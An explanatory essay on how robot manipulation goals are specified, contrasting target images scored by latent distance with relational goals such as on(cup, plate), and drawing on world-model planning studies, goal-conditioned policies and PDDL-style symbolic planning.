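# Robot goals stated as object relations compared with target images

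## Goals as sets of acceptable scenes

In robotics, a goal is a description of how the world should be when the robot finishes. For robots that handle objects, two kinds of goal are common. A target image is a picture of the desired final scene. A relational goal is a list of relations between objects, such as "cup on plate", that must all hold at the end. The two usually specify different goals, as a small example shows.

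A table holds a cup, a plate, a napkin and a lamp, and a robot arm is bolted to one side. A user wants the robot to put the cup on the plate. She can put it there herself, photograph the table, move the cup back and give the robot the photograph. Or she can type `on(cup, plate)`.

### What the robot has to work with

The state is the full physical condition of the scene at one moment. In *Rearrangement*, a report proposing a standard task for their field, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) describe the state as one position and one orientation for every rigid part. For the table, that means six numbers for each of the four objects (three for position and three for orientation) and seven joint angles for a typical arm, or thirty-one numbers without the gripper. This count assumes the napkin is stiff and folded, because the report's definition excludes cloth, liquids and rope.

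An arm can read its own joint angles, but it has to infer the other twenty-four numbers from observations, which are sensor outputs such as camera images or depth readings. If the lamp stands between the camera and the napkin, the napkin still has a position in the state but does not appear in the observation. For this reason, Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation, distinguishes the true state from the planner's estimate of it, and warns that failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book.

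A policy is the rule a robot uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as input, so one trained policy can carry out many tasks, such as putting the cup on the plate or moving the napkin under the lamp. The goal can be given as a task number, an image or a sentence.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a policy, which maps observations and goals to actions, as part of a world model only if it also predicts what will happen. With a world model, a robot can test sequences of actions before it moves. The system in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), built at Meta, uses a world model to search for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a single target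 image. It measures closeness by latent distance, the distance between two images after an encoder has turned each into a list of numbers. Neither a policy nor a world model requires the goal to be an image.

### From one state to a set

The user would be just as happy with the cup two centimetres further left. She would accept many final states, and the set of all world states that count as success for a goal is formally called its goal set.

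*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper about training robots on their own failed attempts, pairs every goal g with a function that returns 1 for any state that achieves the goal and 0 for all others. Requiring one exact state is a special case, in which the function returns 1 only if the state equals g. The paper's simulated tasks instead set a target position for a box or a puck, and the robot succeeded if the object came within a fixed tolerance of it, regardless of where the arm was.

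The arm's resting place is a nuisance variable there, a part of the state that does not matter to the task. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) lets the user pick the nuisance variables when setting the goal. The user supplies a reference state and marks each number in it with a one if it matters or a zero if it doesn't. The robot succeeds if the average squared error over the numbers marked with ones stays under a tolerance.

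If only the cup's three position coordinates count, and the cup lands one centimetre off in two directions, the average squared error is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. If the gripper's position along the table also counts, and the gripper stops 40 centimetres from its reference position, the average rises to (1 + 1 + 0 + 1600)/4, or about 400. The attempt now scores as a clear failure instead of a near miss, although the cup is in the same place.

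Marking coordinates still does not fully capture "on the plate". It can fix the cup to the spot where the plate stood in the reference state, but if somebody has since moved the plate, a cup on bare table at the right height passes the test. The user wants a particular relation between the cup and the plate, wherever the two are. Batra and colleagues rightly point out that plain coordinates are often enough in a sparse scene, though only by accident. If the cup has to finish a few millimetres above the tabletop and a saucer is the only thing to stand it on, a test of height is enough, but it may not be if the cup could also rest on a folded napkin.

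### Predicates and scene graphs

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on one or more objects, such as on(x, y). Filling in particular objects gives a grounded predicate, such as on(cup, plate), which is either true or false in any given state. A relational goal is a list of grounded predicates that must all be true at the end. Quartey explains why this produces large goal sets: a book can lie at many places on a table while on(book, table) stays true, so physically different scenes share one symbolic description. This shared description is useful as long as the differences it omits do not matter to the reasoning at hand.

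Relations also appear in scene graphs, which describe a scene with objects as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Scene graphs were first used for flat images. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) surveys the version that robots now use, in which each node occupies a definite region of space and the links carry labels like "next to" or "contained in". Once the cup is in place, a graph of the user's table would contain the link from cup to plate and many others, such as plate on table, lamp on table and napkin next to plate. Her typed goal contains only the link from cup to plate.

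Simulated benchmarks routinely define success with predicates. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) follows LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and needs only five predicates for the tasks in four suites: On, In, Open, Close and TurnOn. For instance, On(bowl, plate) requires the plate to be holding up the bowl. The simulator checks this from its own record of the scene, and a run succeeds if every predicate in the goal holds before time runs out. Some of the longer tasks have two goals that the robot must reach in the order written. A set of final states can't express that order, or a constraint such as "keep the cup away from the lamp on the way", so these requirements need a richer language.

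### One wish, two goal sets

Taken literally, the user's photograph requires a final scene that would produce the same picture. The cup must stand at the same spot on the plate with its handle at the same angle. The plate, napkin and lamp must be where they were, and the arm must return to where it was when she took the photograph. The goal set is therefore a very small part of all possible states.

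The goal on(cup, plate) accepts far more scenes than the photograph does. The cup can stand anywhere inside the plate's rim with its handle pointing in any direction. The plate can be at the far end of the table, and the napkin and lamp can be on the floor. The photograph fixes nearly all of the thirty-one numbers, as finely as the camera can resolve. If the test requires an upright cup, the relation tightly fixes three quantities (the cup's height above the plate and its tilt in two directions) and bounds two more (the sideways offsets between cup and plate). The scene can still vary in twenty-six other ways, limited only by gravity and the fact that two objects cannot occupy the same space.

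A target image can be less strict than a stated relation, although some researchers write as if the image were always the stricter of the two. *RT-Sketch* (2024), about robots that work from hand-drawn sketches, calls goal images "over-specified" compared with language. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses image-based goals as its example of a constraint so strict that only one state satisfies it. Batra and colleagues warn that a goal image may instead be underspecified, because an object missing from the picture could be anywhere out of view, and because a picture can be a poor way to ask for one thing inside another.

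Both complaints are correct, since they concern different parts of the state. A picture constrains everything in view, whether or not anyone cares about it, and constrains hidden things hardly at all. Had the user wanted a sugar lump in the cup, a photograph from the side would have fixed the pose of the arm and left out the sugar. So the image's goal set need not even sit inside the set she had in mind. (No working robot demands identical pixels, of course. How close is close enough depends on the encoder and the threshold, which makes the real boundary of an image's goal set hard to draw.)

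### The rearrangement report

Batra and colleagues' definition of rearrangement includes this gap between what someone wants and how they express it. They define the task as bringing a physical environment into a specified goal state, which covers laying a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a shelf. Each task has a set of acceptable goal states, S⋆. They suggest describing S⋆ with a finite list of predicates, so that a state belongs to S⋆ when every predicate is true.

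The robot does not receive S⋆. It receives a goal specification g, which a function φ computes from the starting state s₀ and the acceptable set:

g = φ(s₀, S⋆)

The experiment's designer keeps S⋆ and scores the result against it. The formula includes the starting state because some specifications describe a change ("twenty centimetres to the left") instead of an end point.

The report describes several kinds of g. A GeometricGoal gives coordinates or a movement for each object that should move. A LanguageGoal is a sentence, which many different end states typically satisfy. With an ExperienceGoal, the robot explores the finished scene before someone disturbs it, and is then asked to "make it like it was before".

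An ImageGoal is a picture of one member of S⋆, so it includes nuisance variables. The designer may accept many arrangements of the table, but the function φ selects only one, and the image doesn't show the robot which features matter. The report proposes resolving underspecification with a sequence of images from well-chosen camera positions. This should work for hidden objects, but it doesn't identify which visible features are optional. The report's remarks on the ExperienceGoal include a better remedy for that problem, which is to let the robot also experience scenes that do not satisfy the goal, so that it can separate important attributes from unimportant ones.

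A PredicateGoal gives the robot a set of predicates to satisfy, such as on(plate1, table1), which can be the same list that defines S⋆. Somebody must first define the predicates, name the objects, match each name to a thing in the scene, and supply a test for each predicate. The test might be a threshold on positions, a neural network that evaluates the current state, or a check of whether the microwave is on. A predicate classifier is a rule or model that uses sensor data to decide whether a grounded predicate is true, and using a PredicateGoal on a physical robot depends on it.

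Batra and colleagues see the PredicateGoal as a common layer underneath the other kinds of goal, since a program could convert a sentence, for example, into predicates. They concede that it is "not necessarily a natural interface for humans", though it can be a useful one for systems. This matters because people talk, point and take pictures. If they don't write predicates, a person or program has to translate for them, and anything the translation omits never reaches the robot.

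Two tasks in the benchmark *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) have the same goal set but specify it differently. They share a kitchen scene, starting states and five final conditions: the moka pot is on its stove, the frying pan is on its stove, both stoves are on, and the microwave is open. In one task, the agent reads the desired arrangement as text. In the other, it gets a picture and has to work out which parts of the scene belong to the goal. The evaluator checks only the final state, so the agent can work in any order, but a pan that reaches the stove and later slides off earns nothing. An agent that copies the picture down to the angle of the pan's handle scores the same as one that meets the five conditions and ignores the rest.

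When the user replaces her photograph with on(cup, plate), the goal set grows from very small to very large. She is glad that the arm's resting place no longer affects the score, although the robot may still take it into account. She may be less glad if she likes her cup in the middle of the plate with the handle to the right, because the photograph recorded that and the relation does not. Neither goal set size nor cup placement covers on(lamp, table), which is an unstated relation, one that the user expects to hold at the end but did not put in the goal. It would not occur to anyone to ask for it. A robot that knocks the lamp to the floor while delivering the cup still achieves the goal she typed, so the rearrangement report needs a separate "do no harm" test to catch it.

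## What a target image asks a robot to match

A robot given a target image needs a measure of how far any scene is from the one in the image. Most recent systems that plan with a world model use latent distance, which is the distance between the model's encodings of the two scenes. The robot therefore tries to reproduce whatever affects this distance, which may not be what the user cares about.

### From photograph to action

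The planner relies on two trained networks. The encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers, its latent. The predictor p takes a latent and an action and estimates the next latent. Given the camera's current image o₁ and the target image o_g, planning goes like this:

1. The planner encodes both images, which gives z₁ = f(o₁) and z_g = f(o_g).
2. It draws a batch of random action sequences, each H actions long.
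3. For each sequence it runs the predictor H times, feeding every output back in, until it has a predicted final latent ẑ.
4. It scores the sequence by the squared latent distance between ẑ and z_g.
5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats from step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, the robot carries out some or all of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

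The score in step 4 is

C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

which means subtracting one list from the other entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, give the usual settings for LeWorldModel (LeWM), a world model that several of the studies below use as their test bed. Each decision takes 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 predicted futures, and each future covers 25 time steps.

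The planner ranks candidates only by this score. Hara and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Supervise What Decides Success* that planning can therefore succeed only if the candidate with the smallest latent distance also meets the task's success criterion. The usual training objective does nothing to bring this about, because it only rewards accurate prediction of the next latent.

Many encoders produce a separate list of numbers for each small square, or patch, of the image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses an encoder with 256 patches and 1,280 numbers per patch, and its starting cost is the average squared difference over all of those numbers. A patch of bare floor counts as much in that average as a patch containing the thing that has to move.

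### A count of pixels

Some arithmetic on a simplified picture shows how this can go wrong. The picture shows the user's table in black and white at 100 by 100 pixels, and each pixel covers one centimetre. The arm is a dark upright bar 10 pixels wide and 80 tall, the cup is a dark 6-by-6 square, and everything else, including the plate, is white. Dark pixels have the value 1 and white pixels 0. Without an encoder, the squared distance between two pictures is the number of pixels that differ.

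Suppose one candidate plan ends with the cup where the target image has it but the arm two centimetres too far to the right. A strip of 2 × 80 pixels on the arm's left is white where the target is dark, and an equal strip on its right is dark where the target is white, so 320 pixels differ. A second plan ends with the arm in the right place but the cup still on the table where it started. In that case, 36 pixels lack a cup that should be there and 36 show a cup that shouldn't be, so 72 pixels differ. The planner chooses the second plan because its final image has fewer wrong pixels.

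Another defect of the toy picture is that the cost stops rising once the cup is far enough from its target. As the cup slides sideways, the cost rises by 12 for each centimetre until the old and new squares no longer overlap, at six centimetres. Beyond that, the cost is 72 whether the cup is 7 or 70 centimetres away, so a small push toward or away from the target leaves it unchanged.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, credit a 2018 paper with observing that the arm has undue weight in pixel distances, and they give this as the reason for comparing latents instead of pixels. But the latents of trained encoders still have both defects, the loss of direction and the undue weight on the arm. Sakib and colleagues call the first a failure of range and the second a failure of focus. The two are easy to confuse by watching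 the robot, because it stops short of the goal in either case.

### Losing direction far from the goal

To measure range, Sakib and colleagues link recorded frames into a graph. One hop is either five time steps of a recorded run or a jump between two frames with nearly the same latent. For a frame a given number of hops from a goal, they pick two neighbouring frames and check whether the one closer to the goal also has the smaller latent distance to it. In the PointMaze-Medium maze, LeWM's distance is correct in 99% of these comparisons one hop from the goal and 59% at six hops, where chance is 50%. A goal 200 time steps away is typically 34 hops away, and LeWM reaches 13% of such goals.

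A better encoder doesn't seem to help. Sakib and colleagues ran the same comparison with three image encoders (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP), a video-trained encoder (V-JEPA 2) and raw pixels, and performance decayed in much the same way with all of them. Training LeWM for ten epochs instead of one, on a larger maze, raised its score at six hops from 55% to 57%.

You et al. found the same pattern in TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot must go through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Within 12 pixels of one goal that they examined closely, latent distance ordered positions well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with true path length. Over the whole floor, the correlation was −0.17. Some spots far from the goal had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the dot got permanently stuck in one place.

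In TwoRoom, the dot's position determines every pixel, so the images contain no irrelevant detail, yet the planner still fails. Removing irrelevant detail from the goal therefore can't fix this problem. A relational goal wouldn't fix it on its own either, because a predicate is just as false 7 centimetres from the goal as it is 70 centimetres away, so it doesn't measure progress.

A better measure of progress does fix this in mazes. You et al. replaced straight-line latent distance with the shortest path through a graph of training latents, and success on the farthest TwoRoom goals rose from 27% to about 95%. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a small extra network on the planner's own attempts, starting close to the goal and working outwards, and used it to adjust the latents before comparing them. In a similar two-room task, success over 50 trials rose from 54% to 98%. *The Objective Is the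 Bottleneck* (2026) reports that changing only the planner's objective, without retraining the world model, raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 26% to 98%.

Accurate prediction alone is not enough to reach distant targets reliably. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead in the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away. All of this work keeps the goal as a target, usually an image, and tries to improve how the planner reaches it.

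### The weight of the arm

Focus is the failure that concerns irrelevant detail. To measure it, Sakib and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and pushes objects. In a real scene, it is hard to move either the arm or the object without disturbing the other. In simulation, they could place each separately, using inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that put the hand at a chosen point. They did this in 30 configurations for each of eleven tasks, nine of which involve an object.

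They then computed what they call an exchange rate:

exchange rate = (distance caused by moving only the hand 5 cm) ÷ (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by its success threshold)

The success threshold is the largest error at which the benchmark still counts the task as done. When the exchange rate is above 1, a plan that puts the hand in place but leaves the object just outside the threshold scores better than one that completes the task with the hand 5 centimetres off. In the toy picture, shifting the arm by 5 centimetres worsens the score by 2 × 5 × 80 = 800. If the threshold for the cup were 3 centimetres, just missing it would worsen the score by 12 × 3 = 36, so the exchange rate would be 800 / 36, or about 22.

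In raw pixels, the measured rates ranged from 6.3 to 35 across the nine object tasks. Trained encoders lowered the rates, but not enough. DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 gave rates of roughly 2 to 14. CLIP's rate was neutral, at 1.0, on the plate-sliding task and ranged from 1.9 to 16 on the other eight. When Sakib and colleagues compared real start and goal frames, patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance.

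The figure of "14 times" depends on the two lengths chosen. Five centimetres is a noticeable shift for the hand, while the object's error is deliberately a narrow miss. A smaller hand movement or a bigger miss would lower the ratio. The planning experiment is harder to dispute.

Sakib and colleagues ran JEPA-WM, a published Meta-World planner that compares DINOv2 latents, on six of the object tasks, with 12 episodes each. It solved 0 of the 72 episodes. Bad predictions could not be to blame, because the planner tried every candidate sequence in a copy of the simulator. With the same cost function, it closed a drawer every time and reached past a wall, a task that depends only on the arm's position, 96% of the time. The search therefore works, and it finds sequences that score well under the cost function.

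The latents still contained the object's position. A linear readout of the same DINOv2 features located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. But the squared distance also includes much more information about the arm, so the object's position has little effect on it. Sakib and colleagues also trained a cost function on these features that scores the hand's distance to the object before contact and the object's distance to its goal afterwards. With this cost function and the simulator, the planner solved 68% of the episodes. When they replaced the simulator with the learned predictor, success fell back to nearly zero because the predicted latents were too vague about the moment of contact. The planner needed more precise predictions of contact as well as a good cost function.

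*DOCK* (2026) provides independent support. It also keeps the target image but learns a cost function from the object alone. Its planner solved 15 of 21 tasks, as many as a planner with an oracle cost function. Planning with plain distance between frozen features solved at most 9 and left the object 30 centimetres or more from its goal on average. The images contained no arm, so the arm can't fully explain the weaker results. The one object that has to move still occupies only a few of the many patches in the image. *Slot-MPC* (2026) likewise compares predicted and target scenes object by object instead of patch by patch. That should stop a large object from outweighing a small one, but the napkin's position still counts unless someone removes it from the comparison.

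Whether the arm's position matters depends on how the task defines success. Hara and Suzuki list the criteria that the LeWM benchmarks use. In the cube task, the block must be within 4 centimetres of its target, and the hand can be anywhere. In Push-T, where a disk pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface, the criterion combines the disk's error and the block's error into one distance, which must stay under 20 units. An attempt therefore fails if the block is perfectly placed but the disk is 25 units off. When LeWM moves the disk into place but leaves the block behind, as Sakib and colleagues often saw on distant Push-T goals, it meets part of the goal and misses the harder part. The user doesn't care where the arm rests on her table, but the planner can't tell from the photograph that her task differs from Push-T in this way.

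### Aiming at a nearer picture

Using a nearer target image can fix this problem without changing the lopsided cost function. In the Meta-World experiment, Sakib and colleagues changed only the target, replacing the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. This raised the number of episodes the planner solved from 0 to 65 out of 72.

During a demonstration, the hand touches and moves the object, so an arm that closely copies the recorded poses will move the object much as the demonstrator did. Attention to the arm ruined the planning when the target was far away, but it is useful when the target is the next small step of a recorded motion, because the arm's pose can matter during a task even if it doesn't matter at the end.

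Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that the 65 of 72 result is limited evidence. The planner had a demonstration of the same episode it had to solve and tested its actions in an exact simulator, yet it solved only half the pushing episodes. Their practical method, Graph Anchors, has to find its intermediate targets in the world model's ordinary training data. It finds a route through the graph of recorded frames, aims at a frame a couple of moves along, and adds a penalty for jumping between recordings, since a jump may require the object to move with nothing pushing it. On Push-T goals 150 steps away, success rose from 5% to 71%. On the cube task it rose only from 19% to 39%, since a route of recorded frames doesn't help much if the robot fails to grasp the cube. A rival method that retrieves a single matching recording reached 53% on that task.

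For the user with the cup, this method would need recordings of something like her cup moving to something like her plate. It would make the goal image easier to reach but leave her goal set as small as before. When the goal is within a couple of moves, Graph Anchors drops the intermediate targets and aims at the goal image itself, so the robot still finishes by trying to put its arm where it appears in the photograph.

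### Encoders that ignore the background

Another reply is to train the encoder to leave irrelevant detail out of the latent. The concern here is slow features, which are parts of the image that change little or not at all over time, such as the background colour. They are the easiest to predict, so an encoder that learns by predicting its own next latent can do well by representing little else. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reproduces an extreme case by adding a noise pattern to a manipulation dataset. With enough noise, LeWM learned nothing about how the scene responds to actions.

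Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tackle this with an idea called bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they lead to similar futures. They keep a pretrained encoder fixed and train a second, smaller one on top of it. For two scenes with latents w and w′, and actions a and a′ taken from the recordings, training pushes

‖w − w′‖ towards γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

where T is the predictor and γ is a discount factor below 1. Two pictures of the same maze, one with a checkerboard background and one with a colour gradient, have the same future, so they should end up close together. (Sending every picture to the same point would satisfy this perfectly, so a further term in the training keeps the latents spread out.) The planner then uses squared latent distance exactly as before.

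Toso and colleagues compared JEPA-Bisim with DINO-WM, a world model that plans on DINOv2 features directly, after changing the background or adding moving dots. In a maze, DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its success rate under these changes, while JEPA-Bisim lost nothing. On the unaltered maze the two were about equal, at 80% and 78%. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM in the original scenes, 36% against 48%, but its average loss was 7.8%, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM. These losses imply success rates of about 33% for JEPA-Bisim and 25% for DINO-WM in the altered scenes.

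Bisimulation addresses a different problem from the one about the arm. It discards whatever doesn't affect what happens next, such as the wallpaper. The arm's pose determines what every following action will do, so an encoder trained this way should keep the arm, and the napkin too if the arm can bump into it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the robot can control from what it can't, and it kept working with visual distractors that made LeWM fail. But it should also keep the arm, since nothing in the scene is more controllable.

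A target image lacks information about the task. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) supplies some through a task query, which selects the relevant parts of the scene before the model predicts anything. The resulting planner handled moving distractors even when its training data contained none, whereas other world models had difficulty identifying which of several similar moving objects mattered. Vélez García and colleagues supply task information by marking which coordinates count, which lets a policy train on goal sets directly.

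### Goal pictures for a trained policy

Unlike a planner with a fixed distance measure, a goal-conditioned policy can learn which features of a target image to ignore, because it learns from examples how those features relate to actions. If the lighting in the target image never predicts what the demonstrator does, the policy may learn to ignore it.

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens. It studies a practical difficulty with target images, which is producing a picture of a scene that doesn't exist yet. The common solution is an image editor that takes a photograph of the present scene and an instruction, and generates a picture of the result. Chatterjee and colleagues gave pictures from nine such editors to two trained policies in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, without changing the policies, and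 graded the pictures on 15 qualities.

Two of these qualities predicted the robot's success: whether the picture changed the right object, and whether it showed that object in the right final state. Their rank correlations with success were around 0.9 for both policies. For photorealism, they were 0.25 and 0.07. On single-step tasks with one policy, the correlation for photorealism was 0.03, no better than chance. On a second simulated benchmark, SIMPLER-Bridge, the correlations were 0.85 for the right object, 0.66 for the right final state and 0.02 for photorealism.

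These are correlations over eight or nine editors, so the second decimal place means little. The second benchmark is also weak evidence, because the best editor there led to success in only 12 of 96 episodes and the runner-up in 10. But the main contrast is too large to dismiss. These policies evidently weren't stuck trying to reproduce every texture and shadow in the target image, as the simplest version of the complaint about images claims.

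Chatterjee and colleagues argue that spurious changes in a target image, such as an extra object or a shifted background, mislead a policy. Their generator, SGE-Goal, predicts where the moving object is and where it will end up, then generates the target image. Its training penalises any change outside those two regions. The benefit is clearest in chains of tasks, where each generated image becomes the starting point for the next. One policy's success rate fell from 73.1% on single steps to 30.9% on chains of five with SGE-Goal's images, and from 63.3% to 4.4% with images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

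Some of that drop comes from multiplying the success rates of the steps. Five independent steps at 63.3% would all succeed about 10% of the time. Gemini's 4.4% is well below that, while SGE-Goal's 30.9% is well above the 21% that the same calculation gives for it. This fits the idea that stray changes build up from picture to picture, but it doesn't prove it, because an editor that misplaces the target object would also do worse with each step.

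An experiment on a physical robot offers some support for the same conclusion. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy given a goal image with one given a task type and two points clicked on the camera picture, such as the block to push and where to push it. With one block on the table, the goal-image policy moved it correctly in 60% of trials and the point policy in 85%. With three blocks, the success rates were 40% and 70%. Across all five cluttered set-ups, with ten trials each, the goal-image policy succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and the point policy in 31.

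To make each goal image, a person first did the task by hand. Bui and colleagues suspect that the person sometimes nudged a neighbouring block, and that the robot then focused on this change at the expense of the task. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing goal images with and without disturbed neighbours. If they are right, the policy had no way to distinguish the accidental change from the intended one.

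Chatterjee and colleagues also report a result that favours pictures. The policy that scored 73.1% on single steps with an image and a sentence scored 59.0% with the sentence alone. On chains of five steps, the scores were 30.9% and 0.2% respectively. This suggests that the geometric detail in a picture is useful when the picture is right, but it doesn't settle how well relational goals would work, because a sentence is not a list of predicates.

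Having to specify a complete scene is a problem even when a user knows exactly what she wants. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) points out that people in robotics usually specify a target placement for one object, which fixes a few coordinates, while the encoder represents the entire scene. The system has to fill in the rest to get a target latent. It can copy most of it from the current scene, but some of the scene may change along the way, and a network that averages over the possibilities can return a latent that no real picture would produce. A system that renders a scene graph as a target image also has to fill in missing information, because the graph contains no exact positions.

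### What a detailed picture leaves open

Latent distance can't recover information the camera didn't capture. Suppose a user wants a spoon put away in a drawer, and her target photograph shows the drawer closed. A robot that sweeps the spoon off the far edge of the table produces the same picture. Its latent distance to the target is zero, and a better encoder wouldn't help because the pixels are identical in both cases. The grounded predicate in(spoon, drawer) distinguishes the two scenes, provided the robot can check it.

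The same problem arises with other facts that a camera doesn't record. A photograph won't show whether the lid on a jar is screwed tight or just resting on it, or whether a mug is the user's own or an identical one. From a low camera, a cup just in front of a plate may look very much like a cup on the plate.

Whole-image distance returns a number for any pair of pictures, so it gives no warning when the goal image hides the object that has to move. In one of the 21 tasks in *DOCK*, the goal image hid that object, and the paper's object-based cost returned no score. The task still failed, but a system that detects a missing target can at least request another picture.

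Encoding also blurs what the picture does show. A photograph may fix the cup's position to the millimetre, but the planner compares latents in which a difference of a couple of centimetres is hard to detect. Hara and Suzuki tested how precisely latents record the hand's position in a cube-stacking task that allowed an error of 2 centimetres. Reading the position from LeWM's latent gave a typical error of 3.2 centimetres, and three pretrained encoders gave errors between 2.1 and 4.0. So the arm can account for most of the distance between two latents even when they don't record its position precisely enough for the task. Training LeWM to make the hand's position readable cut the error to 0.14 centimetres, but success improved, from 30% to 35%, only when they did the same for the cube.

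Batra and colleagues propose extra views, and one into the open drawer would show whether the spoon is inside. But if the planner adds up the latent distances from all the views, each new camera that can see the arm adds another penalty when the arm isn't where the target images show it.

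## What a goal stated as relations asks for

The goal `on(cup, plate)` specifies one fact about the final scene and leaves everything else open. The robot has to find actions that make that fact true, but it doesn't have to infer which parts of a picture matter, as it would with a target image.

### The formal definition

Huang, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Points2Plans*, use the word "fact" for the claim that a grounded predicate is true. A relational goal joins its facts with "and", written ∧, which makes it a conjunction:

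g = g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ g_M

If gⱼ(s) is 1 when the fact holds in state s and 0 when it doesn't, the goal set is

S(g) = {s : g₁(s) = g₂(s) = … = g_M(s) = 1}

Each fact is true in some set of states, and the goal set is the overlap of these sets, so adding a fact can shrink the goal set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Adding on(napkin, table) rules out scenes with the napkin on the floor. Adding above(cup, plate) changes nothing, because a cup on a plate is already above it. The notation also allows the user to add on(plate, cup), but this empties the set because the cup and the plate can't hold each other up.

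A single conjunction of relations can't express a choice between objects. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model translates the instruction "Put two of the boxes under the rack" into three conjunctions, one for each pair of the red, green and blue boxes in the scene, and satisfying any of them is enough. An instruction to put five of ten boxes under the rack would need 252 such conjunctions.

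### "Cup on plate" in a planning language

The notations of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, and PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language from 1998, have shaped how planners write such goals. In *Sequential Manipulation Planning on Scene Graph*, Jiao, Niu and colleagues (2022) call PDDL a milestone that standardised task planning, but they think it handles geometry badly.

In STRIPS-style planning, a state s is a set of facts and so is a goal g. The robot has succeeded when every fact in the goal is also in the state, or g ⊆ s. In PDDL, the user's problem looks like this:

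```
(:objects cup plate napkin lamp table)
(:init (on cup table) (on plate table)
       (on napkin table) (on lamp table)
       (handempty))
(:goal (on cup plate))
```

A second file describes the actions. A simple version of placing is:

```
(:action place
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (handempty)
                     (not (holding ?x))))
```

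The names with question marks are slots for objects. The precondition must be true before the robot acts, and the effects add two facts to the state and delete one. The matching action, pick, requires on(x, y) and an empty hand. It adds holding(x) and deletes the other two facts. (A realistic version would also check that x is light enough to lift and that y has room.)

The planner infers that the cup is off the plate because the starting state above doesn't list it as on the plate. This inference relies on the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from a state is false. Five objects form 20 ordered pairs, so without the assumption the user would have to list 16 false `on` facts as well as the four true ones.

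The closed-world assumption applies to states, not goals. As a state, {on(cup, plate)} means that the cup is on the plate and nothing else is on anything. The same set used as a goal requires only that the cup be on the plate, and allows any arrangement of the other objects. A planner that applied the assumption to the goal would also try to clear the plate, the napkin and the lamp off the table.

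### Partial and complete goals

The user's goal is partial because any relation she didn't list can end up true or false. A complete goal fixes every relation in the vocabulary for every pair of objects, as a full scene graph does. With `on` as the only relation, a complete goal fixes 20 yes-or-no values. Her goal fixes one and leaves 19 open, which gives 524,288 combinations, nearly all of them physically impossible. Even a complete goal lets the cup sit anywhere on the plate unless the vocabulary contains finer relations.

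Jiao and colleagues plan towards a complete goal, a graph of the whole scene that records what supports what. They compare it with a graph of the present scene using graph edit distance, which is the lowest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into the other. Each change corresponds to an action: deleting a link means picking an object up, inserting a link means placing it, and changing a door's label means opening or closing it. The user's table needs two changes, deleting the link from table to cup and inserting one from plate to cup. The planner then sorts the actions into a workable order, so that the robot opens a cabinet door before putting anything inside.

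A complete graph can specify an impossible arrangement. In one example, the goal places a box and a cylinder side by side in a cabinet that is too small. The system is allowed to repair such a goal with a genetic algorithm, which rearranges the supporting links until everything fits. Here, it stacks one object on the other. Presumably whoever drew the graph wanted both objects in the cabinet and didn't much care what each one stood on. The stack would have satisfied a partial goal of in(box, cabinet) and in(cylinder, cabinet) without any repair.

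A goal stated as relations can still be too specific. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) turns a goal image into a true or false value for every predicate it has learned, and its planner searches until every value matches. The resulting goal leaves out exact positions but includes any relation the image happens to show.

### Searching through symbols

The oldest way to pursue a relational goal is to search. Breadth-first search, which *STRIPS-WM* uses, tries every action whose preconditions hold in the starting state, computes the resulting states, and checks whether any of them meets the goal. If none does, it repeats the process from those states. On the user's table, the robot could pick up any of four objects and then place it on any of four others. Of these 16 two-step plans, only picking up the cup and placing it on the plate reaches the goal.

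Each extra step multiplies the number of possible plans. Jiao and colleagues set the task of stacking two to ten plates in order of size. The time taken by PDDLStream, a version of PDDL that can sample object positions, grew exponentially with the number of plates. Their own graph method was much faster than PDDLStream with more than six plates and slightly slower with fewer.

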